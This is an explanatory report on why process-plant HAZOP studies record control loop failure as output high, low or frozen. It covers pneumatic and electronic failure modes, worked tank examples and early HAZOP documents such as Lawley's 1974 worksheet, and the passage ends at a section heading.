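# Why process HAZOP records control loop failure as output high, low or frozen, and whether the record fits learned controllers

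## What a HAZOP team records when a control loop fails

In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a small team works through the design of a process plant, such as a refinery, chemical works or dairy, and asks how each section could depart from what its designers intended. Companies usually hold the study late in design, before construction begins, and often hold another when they modify a running plant. Primatech, an American consultancy that trains HAZOP leaders and sells them software, describes HAZOP as the world's most common method of process hazard analysis.

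Many of the problems a HAZOP team records begin with instruments. A control loop, the equipment that holds a level or temperature steady without an operator adjusting the valve, can fail in many ways. In the study's worksheets, the team usually reduces these to three: the loop's output went high, went low, or froze. This report calls that practice the three-state record. To understand what it includes and omits, readers need to know how the team produces the worksheet and what a loop consists of.

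### How the study runs

The *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), which the New South Wales Department of Planning in Australia wrote for companies that need its consent to build, suggest a team of five to eight people: a chairperson from outside the project, the engineers responsible for the design, the process, the electrical systems and the instruments, and the person who will run the plant. The team works from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows every vessel, pipe, valve and instrument.

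The team divides the drawing into sections, called nodes, which are mostly single pipes and vessels. For each node, the process designer explains the design intention, which is what should flow, how fast, and at what temperature and pressure. The chairperson then takes the team through a list of guide words. The classic set has seven. "No", "more" and "less" concern quantity. "As well as" means that everything intended happens together with something extra, such as an impurity, and "part of" means that only some of it happens. "Reverse" means that the opposite of the intention happens, and "other than" means that something quite different happens instead.

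A HAZOP team forms a deviation by joining a guide word to a parameter, so "more" and "flow" make "more flow". Some pairs, such as "no temperature", don't make sense, and others need rewording. Many teams instead work from a ready-made list of deviations, where "more flow" appears as "high flow" and "no flow" as "zero flow".

For every deviation that could really happen, the team asks what would cause it and what would follow. Feltoe (2008), in *Adding Failure Effects to HAZOP*, insists that the team must work out the consequence as if the protective equipment had failed too, because otherwise it would not see the hazard. Newcomers tend to miss this. The team then lists the safeguards, judges whether they are enough, and assigns someone an action if they are not. The meeting is for finding problems, which can be solved later.

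HAZOP is slow. Primatech estimates two hours for a simple node and four to six hours or more for a complicated one. Feltoe, a New Zealand consultant who had used his own variant of the method in about 100 studies when he wrote, describes how people's attention fades when "high flow" comes up for the 57th time. A tired team has good reason to like a short, standard entry.

### A tank and its control loop

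A control loop has three parts. A transmitter measures something and sends the measurement as a signal. A controller compares that signal with a set point, the value the operator wants, and computes an output. A final element, usually a valve, moves according to that output. *Control systems*, a guidance page from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also includes the utilities (electricity and compressed air), since no part of the loop works without them.

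In a simple example, a tank supplies liquid to the rest of a plant at whatever rate the plant draws it. A level transmitter measures how full the tank is, and a level controller, LC-1, adjusts a valve on the inlet pipe to replace the liquid drawn. The valve needs air to open. Training notes from the University of Alaska Fairbanks explain that a rising air signal opens valves of this kind and that they slam shut if the air is lost. LC-1 must therefore lower its output when the level rises, which makes it a reverse-acting controller. If the valve were on the outlet pipe instead, LC-1 would have to raise its output as the level rose, and would be direct-acting.

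Here is how part of a worksheet for the inlet pipe might look.

| Deviation | Cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More flow | LC-1 output high | Inlet valve opens fully; tank overflows | High-level alarm on a separate transmitter | Check that the operator has time to stop the inflow |
| More flow | LC-1 output frozen, and the plant then draws less | Level creeps up; tank may overflow | Same alarm | As above |
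| No flow | LC-1 output low | Inlet valve shuts; tank empties and the outlet pump runs dry | None | Consider a low-level trip on the pump |
| No flow | Supply pump stops | As above | None | As above |

A HAZOP team records loop failure in the cause column, as it would a stopped pump. It records the resulting change in flow as the deviation and any overflow that follows as the consequence.

The frozen entry is harder to fit to the guide words than high or low, because a frozen output does not change the flow, at least at first. It becomes "more flow" only because the flow was intended to replace what the plant draws, and the plant now draws less. It can cause "no flow" only if the valve was shut when the loop failed. A team that goes strictly by its guide words could therefore easily miss a frozen output.

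Published worksheets are looser than this example, and each of those below contains only part of the three-state record. The New South Wales guidelines include sample minutes for an invented kerosene distillation unit. The minutes list "flow controller fault" as the cause of high flow in the feed pipe, with no direction of failure. Under low or zero flow, they list a failed pump and a jammed valve but not the controller, although a controller that shuts its valve would also stop the feed. The omission matters little in that plant because low flow is harmless there. A teaching worksheet from University of Michigan SafeChE (2021) lists "failure of the level gauge" as a cause of higher level in a tank, again with no direction.

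Feltoe's own example is much closer to the habit of recording loop failures as high, low or frozen. For each pipe, he lists equipment failures before applying the guide words. His sheet for a debutaniser, a column that boils butane out of a heavier liquid, starts with 14 failures. Eight of them come from four control loops, each listed once as failing high and once as failing low. He has no entry for a frozen loop.

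### Three things that "output" can mean

Feltoe's sheet also uses "fails high" in a way that is easy to misread. Its first line lists the cause "FC-1 Fails Hi", where FC-1 is the feed controller, beside the deviation *low* flow. Feltoe means that the transmitter reads higher than the actual flow, so the controller closes the valve and the flow drops. A reader who thought "fails high" meant that the controller's output had gone to the top of its range would expect high flow if the valve needs air to open.

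"Output" can refer to the transmitter's signal, to the controller's output or to the position of the valve, and a fault that is high at one of these points may well be low at the next. Some arithmetic on the tank makes this plain. Let the level and the output both run from 0 to 100 percent, let the set point be 50, and let LC-1 follow the simplest possible rule:

output = 50 + 2 × (50 − reading)

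Suppose a half-open valve supplies exactly what the plant draws, so the tank settles with the level and the output both at 50. If the transmitter fails and reads 100, the rule gives −50, so the output goes to 0, the valve shuts and the tank drains. If it fails and reads 0, the rule gives 150, so the output goes to 100, the valve opens fully and the tank overflows.

If the transmitter reads only 10 points too high, the output drops from 50 to 30, less liquid comes in, and the true level falls until the reading is back at 50. By then the output is also back at 50. The true level is 40, but an operator looking at the screen has no reason to suspect a fault. Feltoe means this kind of offset, which the loop keeps correcting for, when he writes that the transmitter "fails high". The controller's output does not end up high, low or frozen.

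| Fault | Transmitter signal | Controller output | Inlet valve | True level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter jumps to the top of its range | High | Low | Shut | Falls |
| Transmitter drops to the bottom of its range | Low | High | Fully open | Rises |
| Transmitter reads 10 points too high | Returns to set point | Returns to 50 | Half open | Settles 10 points low |
| Controller output goes to the top of its range | High, correctly | High | Fully open | Rises |
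| Valve loses its air | Low, correctly | High | Shut | Falls |

In the last line, the valve has closed because it lost its air supply. The level is falling, and LC-1 raises its output to the maximum, which has no effect. An engineer who read the output afterwards would find it high, although the valve was closed.

A frozen transmitter does not always give a frozen output either. If the signal sticks at exactly 50, LC-1 holds its output at 50. If it sticks at 60, the simple rule gives a constant output of 30. But most plant controllers also add up the gap between reading and set point over time, and such a controller would keep lowering its output until it reached 0.

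The choice of valve can reverse the signs again. A high air signal shuts a valve that needs air to close. Operators find this confusing, and a contributor to the trade magazine Control Global recommends that 0 percent on the screen should always mean closed and 100 percent open, whichever way the valve moves when it loses air. This is sensible for operators, but the number on the screen and the air pressure at the valve may then move in opposite directions.

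The safeguards depend on which part of the loop has failed. *Fail-Safe Design of Process Control Loops* (2006), a design guide from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, describes a heater whose temperature transmitter loses its signal. The controller responds as it would to a cold process and adds heat, and the high-temperature alarm does not sound. An alarm for a low signal would catch a sudden loss, but not a gradual one. The guide therefore recommends a further alarm connected directly to the sensor. For the same reason, the New South Wales minutes call for a high-level alarm independent of the level controller.

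Feltoe concludes that a team need only consider the transmitter. He argues that its failure is the loop's worst case, since the operator will not know that it has happened, and that a separate entry for the valve is "unnecessary repetition". He is mostly right about the flow, because a valve that a false reading drives wide open passes as much liquid as one that breaks wide open. But his argument fails for a valve that sticks halfway, which resembles neither a high reading nor a low one. Others record the valve instead. A sample row in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LOPC Survey* (2023) describes the failure only by the valve's position. The deviation is high pressure, and the cause is a pressure regulator that "fails open".

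In what follows, "output high", "output low" and "output frozen" always refer to the controller's output.

### What the record is for

A HAZOP works backwards from a deviation to its causes. The New South Wales guidelines contrast it with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the team starts from each piece of equipment and traces how every way it can fail would affect the plant. A HAZOP team needs only a believable cause for a deviation such as "more flow", so it can stop at "LC-1 output high" without knowing whether an amplifier burned out, a nozzle blocked or a technician typed the wrong number.

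Feltoe deliberately lists the effects of failures without their mechanisms, arguing that any credible failure deserves consideration. If the consequence is serious and the failure likely enough, the team can assign an action to study the mechanism later.

The next step in a safety assessment does not require knowing the mechanism either. HSE tells companies to treat the failure of an ordinary control system as an event that can start an accident, and not to count the system as protection against one. Companies may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for such a system, or roughly one failure in eleven years. An analyst can work out how good the separate protection has to be from the cause, the consequence and the rate, without knowing how the controller works.

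The cause column misses one kind of trouble altogether, because nothing in the loop has failed. In the New South Wales example, a pump that circulates hot oil stops. The distillation column cools, its temperature controller correctly calls for more gas, and the furnace overheats. The controller's part appears under consequences, and only because someone on the team understood what a healthy controller would do.

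That kind of foresight is easy enough with one measurement, one valve and a one-line rule, but harder with other equipment. The Los Alamos guide warns that some digital controllers fail in unpredictable ways. HSE, on a page written while parts of the main international standard for electronic safety systems were still in draft, told companies to treat any learning system in direct control of a process as novel and to assess its risks accordingly. Two questions about the three-state record therefore need answers. The first is whether it came from the equipment of the time, the guide words or the needs of the engineers who size relief valves. The second is what a team assumes about a controller when it writes "high", "low" or "frozen".

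## How pneumatic and analog equipment fails: evidence from its design

A pneumatic controller has few possible outputs when it fails. Its output is an air pressure, which can rise to the supply pressure, fall to atmospheric pressure or, if something traps the air, stay where it was. This is good evidence that the high and low states in HAZOP records came from the equipment of the time, but weaker evidence for the frozen state.

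Process control developed in petroleum and chemical plants, where, as Higham and Mostia explain in *Pneumatic Instrumentation*, the materials made the surroundings hazardous and the instruments had to be unable to ignite them. Air lines met this requirement because they make no sparks. Nagy (1992), in *Introduction to Chemical Process Instrumentation*, dates transmitters with a standard pneumatic signal to the 1950s, when plants were growing fast and companies needed to run them from a central point. The pneumatic controller was the chemical industry's main instrument for a long time. Electronics had replaced it by the time Nagy wrote, but the valves still ran on air.

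### A signal made of air

Pneumatic instruments depend on a flapper and nozzle. NPTEL's *Components of a pneumatic controller*, from an Indian programme of online engineering courses, describes how air at constant pressure enters a tube through a narrow orifice and escapes through a nozzle at the other end. The flapper is a flat plate just in front of the nozzle. When it moves closer, less air escapes and the pressure in the tube rises. A movement of a few thousandths of a millimetre gives a usable change in pressure. By convention, the signal runs from 3 pounds per square inch (psi) at the bottom of the range to 15 psi at the top, so a half-full tank gives 9 psi.

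A controller also has a way to balance itself. In the design shown in *pneumatic pid controllers*, a textbook page, the transmitter's signal pushes up one end of a beam, which moves the flapper towards the nozzle. The pressure behind the nozzle rises, and a bellows applies that pressure to the other end of the beam until the beam is nearly back where it started. The output is the pressure needed to bring it back. The holes that the air flows through have to be small to save air, so they take a long time to fill a long tube. *Pilot Valves and Pneumatic Amplifying Relays* describes the usual remedy, a relay that amplifies the flow.

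Holes that small can block. If dirt plugs the nozzle, air keeps coming in through the orifice and can't get out, so the pressure climbs to that of the supply, usually about 20 psi. If dirt plugs the orifice instead, the air in the tube leaks out through the nozzle and the pressure drops to zero. A broken output tube has the same effect. If the feedback bellows splits, nothing rebalances the beam, and even a tiny difference between measurement and set point sends the output to one end of its range or the other. Some instruments have a relay that reverses the signal, which swaps high and low but doesn't add another way for the output to fail.

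Partial faults mostly follow the same pattern. If dirt narrows the controller's nozzle, the output rises a little, the bellows pushes back, and the instrument settles close to its old position. If some error remains, the level in the tank shifts and the controller responds to that. The fault becomes visible only when it is too large to correct, and by then the output is at a limit. A broken controller therefore tends towards the ends of the normal 3 to 15 psi output range.

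It is much harder to think of a fault that would leave the output at 9 psi. A steady pressure depends on air constantly flowing both in and out. A crushed tube could trap air between the crushed point and the valve, but even a tiny leak would eventually let it out.

### Springs and locks

The valve is simpler still, with air pushing on a flexible diaphragm, a spring pushing back, and the stem settling where the two forces balance. If the air fails, the spring alone moves the stem. Samson, a German valve maker, offers the same kind of actuator with the springs on either side of the diaphragm, so that loss of air moves the stem down and shuts the valve in one version, and moves it up and opens the valve in the other.

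The designer chooses which way a valve fails according to what is in the pipe. In Nagy's examples, valves on fuel lines have to close and those on cooling water lines can open. Another textbook page, *valve failure mode*, warns against choosing by habit. A valve that needs air to open is easier to understand, because more signal gives more flow, but it shuts when the air fails, and in some services that is dangerous. In the tank example the inlet valve shuts, so the designer evidently considered an overflow worse than a dry pump.

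In some services, neither a fully open nor a fully closed valve is safe. The designer can then fit a lock that closes off the actuator when the supply pressure drops, so that the valve stays put. *UFC 3-430-11*, a US government design standard, counts locking, opening and closing all as fail-safe, depending on which upsets the plant least. It allows springless actuators only where a spring type can't do the job. This restriction is sensible because a springless valve that loses its air has nothing to drive it open or closed, and the force of the fluid on the plug can make it drift.

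Nagy reproduces a standard specification sheet for ordering control valves, in which line 10 reads "Action on power failure (open, close, stay)". These options resemble "output high, output low, output frozen", and the resemblance is the best single piece of design evidence that the three states came from equipment. But the sheet describes the valve rather than the controller's output, and it covers only the loss of air or power. The designer also picks one of the three options for the manufacturer to build, whereas a HAZOP team is supposed to consider all three. If the habit did come from valve specifications, someone turned a list of options for one event into a list of outcomes for every event. Only the writings of the people who developed HAZOP could show whether this happened.

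A contributor to Control Global lists four responses to a loss of air or power, rather than three: close, open, stay in the last position, or continue throttling, which requires some reserve supply. The contributor also notes that a plant's air system can be very large, so its pressure may fall gradually. A spring-opposed valve then passes through the intermediate positions before reaching the end of its travel. This hardly matters in a slow process such as filling a tank, but in a fast process the valve's movement could be a hazard as well as its final position.

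Nagy advises choosing a valve that delivers the largest flow the process needs at about 85 percent of its travel. Such a valve passes more than that when fully open, so "output high" means a flow above the normal range.

### What Isaac told the chemical engineers in 1960

A. H. Isaac worked for Foxboro-Yoxall, a British instrument company. His 1960 paper to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, *Automatic Control and Instrumentation for Hazardous Processes*, describes what could go wrong with the equipment that firms like his supplied. Isaac firmly favours automatic control, and says that some processes, such as catalytic cracking, are almost impossible to run by hand. But he notes that automation leaves fewer people watching the plant, and that engineers design a control loop for a normal range of conditions. Outside that range, the controller is "a blind device with no power of discretion",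 and it can make a fault elsewhere worse.

Isaac then gives seven reasons why a variable may stray while it is nominally under control. Five of them involve no broken instrument. The plant may demand more than the equipment can give, in which case valves open fully and tanks overflow. A disturbance may come too fast. The supply that the valve regulates may fail, as when the cooling water stops. The plant itself may break. For example, if a coil in a gas-fired heater ruptures, fluid stops flowing past the thermometer and the controller opens the gas valve wide, feeding the fire. Finally, bad adjustment or bad design may make the loop unstable, or drive it to a limit and hold it there.

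These cases fit the three-state record poorly. In several of them the output does go high, but the cause is elsewhere in the plant, and a team that lists "output high" only as an instrument fault will put it in the wrong column. An unstable loop fits even less well, because its output swings up and down without settling. So in 1960 an instrument engineer had already described behaviour that high, low and frozen leave out.

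The other two reasons are failures of the instruments' power and of the instruments themselves. On power, Isaac says pneumatic valves normally have a "fail-safe sense" because a spring opposes the air. Where the designer can't decide which way a valve should fail, as on the main that collects gas from a battery of coke ovens, a stay-put lock can hold it in position.

Isaac doesn't think the lock is entirely safe. It holds the valve wherever it was when the air failed, and air tends to fail when other things are going wrong. By then, the valve may have moved to an extreme position to correct a disturbance. Suppose the plant draws heavily on the tank and LC-1 opens the inlet valve to 95 percent. A power failure then stops the air compressors and most of the equipment drawing the liquid. The lock holds the valve at 95 percent, and the tank overflows if the supply pump is still running. A team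 that assumes a frozen valve is frozen at a moderate opening would miss this. Isaac doesn't cite an actual case, but the argument is believable because a single cause, such as a power cut, can stop both the air supply and other equipment.

Isaac also points out that a break in a local line may cut off air to the transmitter but not to the valve. His example is a gas-fired furnace whose transmitter sends 15 psi at the maximum temperature and 3 psi at the minimum. If the transmitter loses its air, the lost signal registers as a low temperature, as with the heater described earlier, and the burners go to maximum, which can wreck the furnace. The spring in the valve does not prevent this, because the valve still has air. Isaac's remedy is a transmitter whose signal falls as the temperature rises, so that a lost signal registers as a high temperature.

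He treats other parts of the furnace in the same way. A thermocouple measures temperature by producing a small voltage. If it burns through and goes open circuit, a "burn out" device on the controller simulates a high temperature, which shuts the fuel valve. The controller that mixes gas and air sets the gas in proportion to the air, so if the fan fails, the gas drops to zero instead of filling the furnace with an explosive mixture.

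So by 1960 designers were choosing the direction in which a loop would fail. This is strong evidence that instrument engineers naturally thought of failure as "high or low", but it doesn't show how often either happened. Isaac writes that mechanical failure will generally come only from exceptional conditions, such as corrosion or a measurement driven beyond its range, but he gives no counts, and he worked for a company that sold the instruments.

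### The tank, fault by fault

In the tank example, LC-1 lowers its output as the level rises, and the inlet valve needs air to open. The table shows how some pneumatic faults affect that loop, assuming LC-1 has integral action, which keeps moving the output until the reading matches the set point.

| Fault | Level signal | LC-1 output | Inlet valve | Tank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter alone loses its air, or its orifice blocks | Zero; reads as empty | High | Fully open | Overfills |
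| Transmitter's nozzle blocks | Above 15 psi; reads as full | Low | Shut | Empties |
| LC-1's orifice blocks | Falls, correctly | Low | Shut | Empties |
| LC-1's nozzle blocks | Rises, correctly | High | Fully open | Overfills |
| Whole plant loses its air | Zero | Low, for lack of air | Shut | Empties, if the plant still draws |
| Whole plant loses its air, and a lock holds the valve | Zero | Low, for lack of air | Stays where it was | Depends on what the plant then draws |
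| Valve stem sticks | Correct | Moves to one end | Stays where it was | Slowly fills or empties |

A speck of dirt can overfill the tank or empty it, depending on which instrument it lodges in. The effect of losing air also depends on where the loss occurs. If the whole plant loses air, the valve shuts, as the designer intended. If only the transmitter loses air, the valve opens fully and the tank overflows, even though the drawing correctly describes the valve as fail-closed.

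Isaac's backwards transmitter would prevent this. If 15 psi stood for an empty tank and 3 psi for a full one, a lost signal would read as full and the valve would shut. LC-1 would need to raise its output when its input rose, the opposite of what it does now. However, a blocked nozzle in the transmitter would then read as an empty tank and open the valve. A designer who reverses the signal is therefore assuming that it is more likely to disappear than to go too high. Neither the circuit diagram nor the table shows whether that is true, since the table gives each fault one line whether it might happen every year or never.

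### Live zero, and what to do with a dead wire

Electronic instruments replaced the pressure with a current, usually from 4 to 20 milliamperes (mA). The minimum is one fifth of the maximum, as in the 3 to 15 psi signal. Engineers call this nonzero minimum a live zero. An empty tank gives 4 mA and a cut wire gives nothing, so a person with a meter can tell them apart. If the range began at 0 mA, both would read 0 mA.

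A live zero doesn't by itself make the loop safer. A controller that only converts current into level will turn 0 mA into minus 25 percent, and LC-1's rule will then open the inlet valve as far as it would for a reading of zero. Some other device has to detect this impossible level and respond to it.

Electrical faults tend to lower the signal. The guide to fail-safe loops from the Los Alamos laboratory (LANL), which supplied the heater example, considers a transmitter with one pair of wires for power and another for the signal. An open circuit, a short circuit or a fault to ground on either pair cuts off the signal, and a partial short lowers it. A short between particular power and signal wires could raise it, but LANL thinks this unlikely. The guide therefore agrees with Isaac. Where a high value is dangerous, it recommends a sensor whose signal falls as the measurement rises or, if none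 is available, reversing the signal as early in the loop as possible. Reversing it early makes sense because a signal lost before the reversal still reads as a low measurement.

Not every sensor lets the designer choose how a fault will read. A thermistor's resistance falls as it warms, so an open circuit looks very cold and a short circuit looks very hot, and no arrangement of the loop makes both safe. A thermocouple generates its own voltage, and either fault removes it, so the designer can use a burn-out device to make the lost signal read as hot or cold.

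LANL's guide covers lost power, lost air and lost signals, but expressly excludes valves that hold their last position and faults inside the instruments. It is therefore good evidence about outputs that fail high or low, but provides none about frozen outputs.

Transmitters with microprocessors made it possible to signal faults deliberately. Recommendation NE 43 from NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, reserves some currents for this. *NAMUR basic information*, from the automation equipment maker Beckhoff, gives the limits in the 2003 edition. A current between 3.8 and 20.5 mA is a measurement, while one of 3.6 mA or less, or 21 mA or more, signals a fault. On the tank's scale, the fault limits are minus 2.5 percent and about 106 percent, just outside the real range. According to NAMUR's *NE 43 has been revised* (2021), the purpose is to report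 faults early enough for the control system to limit their effects. The 2021 revision also added a safety margin for detecting the signal.

*Failure Mode and Security Jumpers*, from the manual for the PX2088 transmitter, says that the smart version tests itself continuously and, if it finds a fault, drives its output high or low, depending on the position of a jumper on the circuit board. On the tank, one position would shut the inlet valve and the other would open it fully, unless the control system recognised the fault first. A HAZOP team working from a piping and instrumentation diagram would be unlikely to know the jumper's position, so it is sensible to list both directions.

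The PX2088 also shows how such a scheme can miss a failure. Its standard version signals a low failure with 3.75 mA, and only the NAMUR version goes down to 3.6 mA. If a control system applied the 2003 limits strictly, 3.75 mA would fall in the gap between a valid measurement and a fault. Unless someone had adjusted the limits for this signal, the system might well treat it as an almost empty tank.

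Self-tests miss some failures too. Weiss (2017) objects in *No standard adequately addresses instrument failure modes for security and safety* that a transmitter which fails while its current is still between 4 and 20 mA raises no flag under NE 43. He reports several such cases without describing them, and adds that control logic has sometimes marked working sensors as failed. A safety assessment of a PR electronics transmitter puts its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the self-tests detect, at just over 60 percent. Nearly two-fifths of the dangerous failures might therefore never produce a fault current. These are the drifting and stuck readings, which a high-or-low classification handles worst.

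### Why a stuck reading seldom freezes the output

A frozen transmitter does not explain "output frozen" in a worksheet, because integral action keeps driving the output towards a limit, at a rate that can be calculated with simple algebra.

Let e be the error, the set point minus the reading. A controller with integral action has two settings: a gain, Kc, which is the number of points the output moves for each point of error, and an integral time, Ti, in minutes. Its rule is

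output = starting value + Kc × (e + sum of e over time / Ti)

If the reading sticks, e stops changing but the sum keeps growing, by e every minute. The output therefore moves at a steady rate:

change in output per minute = Kc × e / Ti

If the reading sticks at 48 percent, a controller with a set point of 50 percent, a gain of 2 and an integral time of 10 minutes raises its output by 2 × 2 / 10, or 0.4 points a minute. Starting from 50 percent, the output reaches 100 percent in 125 minutes, so the frozen measurement leads to "output high".

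The tank may overflow before then. Suppose that it holds an hour's supply for the plant and is half full, and that the inflow is proportional to the valve opening, with a half-open valve exactly matching the draw. The excess inflow starts at zero and grows by 0.8 percent of the draw every minute, so after t minutes the tank has gained 0.004 × t² minutes' worth of supply. It has room for 30 minutes' worth, so it overflows after about 87 minutes. At that point the screen shows a steady level of 48, and the controller's output is only at 85 percent and still rising, which none of the three entries describes.

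The output does not ramp if the reading sticks at the set point, and it ramps slowly if the reading sticks very close to it. An error of 0.2 points would take almost 21 hours to drive the output to its limit. Some controllers ignore errors inside a small dead band, and some have no integral action. In an old plant with simple level controllers, a frozen reading could quite easily give a frozen output. In most other loops, the output would still go high or low, but later.

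Isaac noticed that integral action can drive the output to its limit without any fault. When operators start up a batch reactor, the temperature stays below its set point for a long time, and the accumulated error pushes the output to its limit. Control doesn't begin until the temperature has passed the set point, so the temperature is bound to overshoot. He recommended a mechanism to cut out integral action during start-up.

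A valve can stick, or a lock can hold it in place, but neither freezes the controller's output. If the valve sticks and the transmitter is healthy, the level drifts, the error grows and the output moves to one end of its range, although the valve doesn't respond. The output itself freezes when an operator leaves the controller in manual, or when equipment holds the last signal. Manual operation isn't a failure, and holding the signal is a design choice. The equipment evidence for "frozen" is therefore mostly about stuck valves and deliberate choices, and much less about how controllers fail.

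### The last value in an early control computer

Some of the clearest deliberate choices come from the first digital control systems. William Aiken worked for Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, an American company that built process control computers. In *Building Reliability Into Digital Process Control Systems*, an undated article from the years when such machines still contained vacuum tubes, he wrote that a control computer might have 6,000 active parts, and that each would have to last 500 years on average for the machine to run for a month between failures.

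Because failures were inevitable, Aiken wanted the computer to detect them before they affected the plant. Just before calculating a new output, the computer solves a test problem that uses all its instructions and part of its memory. If the answer is wrong, it stops and warns the operator, and meanwhile all the outputs can hold their last calculated values. The computer also guards against random errors: if a new output differs too much from the previous one, it keeps the previous one until it has repeated the calculation.

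A sudden loss of power gives no time for any of this, so relays or solenoid valves switch every loop to a standby conventional control system. In the pneumatic version, the designer can make the air pressure hold its present value until the operator has matched the settings and taken over. Early computer control therefore held the last output by design after a failed test, after an implausible result and, in some arrangements, after a power failure.

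But the outputs that Aiken's computer held were mostly set points. The computer sent these to ordinary controllers, within adjustable limit stops, and the controllers moved the valves. If such a computer froze while supervising the tank, LC-1 would keep the level at the last set point, however much the plant drew, so freezing was about the mildest failure possible. Aiken knew that a computer could move the valves directly, but thought this was in many cases an "impractical and uneconomic use of an expensive mechanism". If a computer controlling the valve directly froze, the valve would stay in its last position, and no separate controller would correct the level.

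His advice on transmitters comes even closer to the three-state record. He wants the computer to watch for "hardover" readings (those at an extreme), readings that don't fluctuate when they should, and excessive drift. The first two match the record's high, low and frozen states, though for measurements rather than outputs, and the record leaves out drift. When the computer finds a bad reading, it may substitute another measurement, a value calculated from other variables, a constant, or the last good value. Holding the last reading does not necessarily hold the output, because a controller with integral action will ramp as described above unless someone also stops the integral.

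Aiken described what his company's machines could do and gave no figures from plants that used them. His article shows that holding the last value was an available and respectable option for designers, but not that HAZOP teams took "frozen" from that option.

### A fail-open valve that stayed shut

All of this assumes that the spring in a spring-opposed valve moves it to the intended position. AIChE's *Can a Fail-Open Valve Fail Closed?* (2020) describes a batch reactor where that didn't happen. The valve controlling the reactor's chilled cooling water needed air to close, so that the water would keep flowing if the air or the power failed.

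The reactor's temperature began to rise and set off an alarm. The operator looked at the control screen, which showed the signal to the valve as fully open. The temperature kept rising, and a second alarm signaled low cooling-water flow. The operator spent seven minutes looking for the problem and did not open the emergency bypass. The emergency shutdown system then dumped the reactor's contents into a containment pit, which caused a release to the environment but no injuries.

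The valve had remained shut. A positioner between the controller and the actuator compares the valve's actual position with the position set by the controller, and adjusts the air until they match. The mechanical linkage that transmits the valve's position to the positioner had broken. *Valve Actuators*, a training text, explains that the positioner on a valve of this type should release air until the valve has opened far enough, and then stop. With the linkage broken, the closed valve registered as open, so the positioner would have had no difference to correct and would not have released the air that was holding the valve shut.

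As far as AIChE's account goes, the spring was intact, and the plant hadn't lost its air, so nothing triggered the valve's fail-open action. In the three-state record's terms, the controller's output was at its open end while the valve was closed. The operator saw a reassuring screen just when the bypass was needed. A HAZOP team that read "fail open" on the drawing as a guarantee could have ruled out "valve closes" as a cause of lost cooling.

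According to AIChE, the fail positions on piping and instrumentation diagrams normally cover only the loss of a utility, such as air or electricity. A valve can also fail because of a broken or missing part, dirt, rust, or the material flowing through it. AIChE advises hazard review teams to consider valves that don't move at all and valves that end up somewhere other than their marked position.

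## What early study records and guides say: documentary evidence

No document has been found that first set out the three-state record. The dated documents show a looser practice that developed in stages. By 1974, one of the engineers who developed HAZOP was listing a control valve that fails open or shut. The earliest HAZOP paper found so far that mentions a sticking control valve dates from 1990. Both sources describe the valve, not the controller's output.

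### From method study to HAZOP

HAZOP grew out of trouble with new plants at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), then Britain's largest chemical company. Plants were getting bigger quickly in the early 1960s. Crawley (2018), in *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*, recalls that one para-xylene plant took about three years to reach full capacity, and that a vinyl acetate plant closed for good in 1967 or 1968, within six months of starting up.

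HAZOP came from method study, in which an analyst questions each step of a job to find a better way of doing it. Lihou (1990), in *The Role of Hazops in Getting It Right First Time*, traces HAZOP to a paper by Elliott and Owen of ICI's Mond Division. They examined process designs by asking what, how, when and where, and added "why?" to stimulate further thought. Near the end of the paper, they suggested using the same structured questions in hazard surveys.

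ICI's Heavy Organic Chemicals Division tried the approach on the design of a phenol plant. Kletz (1999), in *Hazop & Hazan*, and Haugen and Rausand, in *Risk Assessment*, date that study to 1963, while Crawley dates it to 1964. Haugen and Rausand describe the technique as "critical examination". Ron Fawcett and Frank Mitchell led the trial of the full method in 1968, on the boiler plant for a unit called Olefines V. Crawley considers these two the real instigators of HAZOP, although few people remember them. He credits most of the later development to their ICI colleagues Lawley, Shipley and Knowlton.

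Crawley also stresses that the division specialised in large continuous plants and meant the study to examine their steady state, in which flows, levels and temperatures stay constant. This may be why "frozen" is missing from the early records, since a frozen output has no effect until something else changes. When offshore oil and gas companies took up HAZOP in the late 1970s, their teams still looked mostly at the steady state. They compensated by talking through the start-up sequence as a case of low flow.

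ICI's petrochemicals division explained HAZOP to its staff in *Safety Newsletter No.96*, in February 1977. The newsletter gives two reasons for preferring HAZOP to a checklist: people don't spot hazards that aren't on the list, and a list that grows to include them eventually becomes so long that nobody wants to use it. The three-state record (high, low or frozen) is itself a small checklist. It is short enough that people will use it, but they still won't spot failures that aren't on it.

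### Lawley's table of 1974

The first paper on the newsletter's reading list is H. G. Lawley's "Operability Studies and Hazard Analysis", from the April 1974 issue of *Chemical Engineering Progress*. It contains probably the best-known HAZOP worksheet, which textbooks still reprint. The worksheet is for a proposed plant that would join small olefin molecules in pairs.

The worksheet covers a pipe through which a pump moves liquid hydrocarbon from storage to a settling tank. A level controller on the tank adjusts a level control valve (LCV) in the pipe, the same arrangement as LC-1 and its inlet valve. In the table as textbooks reprint it, LCV failure appears under three deviations.

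| Deviation | Causes listed together | Main consequence | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | Blocked line, isolation valve shut by mistake, or LCV fails shut | Reactor loses its feed; pump overheats | Low-level alarm on the level controller; return line to protect the pump |
| More flow | LCV fails open, or its bypass is open by mistake | Settling tank overfills | High-level alarm on the level controller; check that the relief valve can cope with overfilling |
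| More pressure | Isolation valve shut by mistake, or LCV closes while the pump runs | Line takes the full pump pressure, or a surge | Check the pressure ratings; slow the valve's movement if necessary |

The "no flow" row lists "LCV fails shut", the counterpart of "LCV fails open". Lawley places both failures at the valve and never lists the controller or the transmitter as a cause. He also groups causes by their effect on flow, so "LCV fails shut" shares a line with a blocked pipe, which also stops the liquid.

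The actions show a drawback of recording the failure at the valve. Both level alarms are on the level controller, so, like the high-temperature alarm on the Los Alamos heater, they depend on a transmitter that may itself have failed. A team that had listed "level transmitter reads low" as a separate cause would have had a reason to ask for an independent alarm.

Lawley has no entry for an LCV that sticks. Under "less flow", where a valve stuck partly shut would fit, he lists a leak. He considers the valve's movement once, under "more pressure", because a valve that closes quickly can send a pressure surge back along a long pipe, but in that case too the valve ends up shut.

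### The guides, and the first valve that sticks

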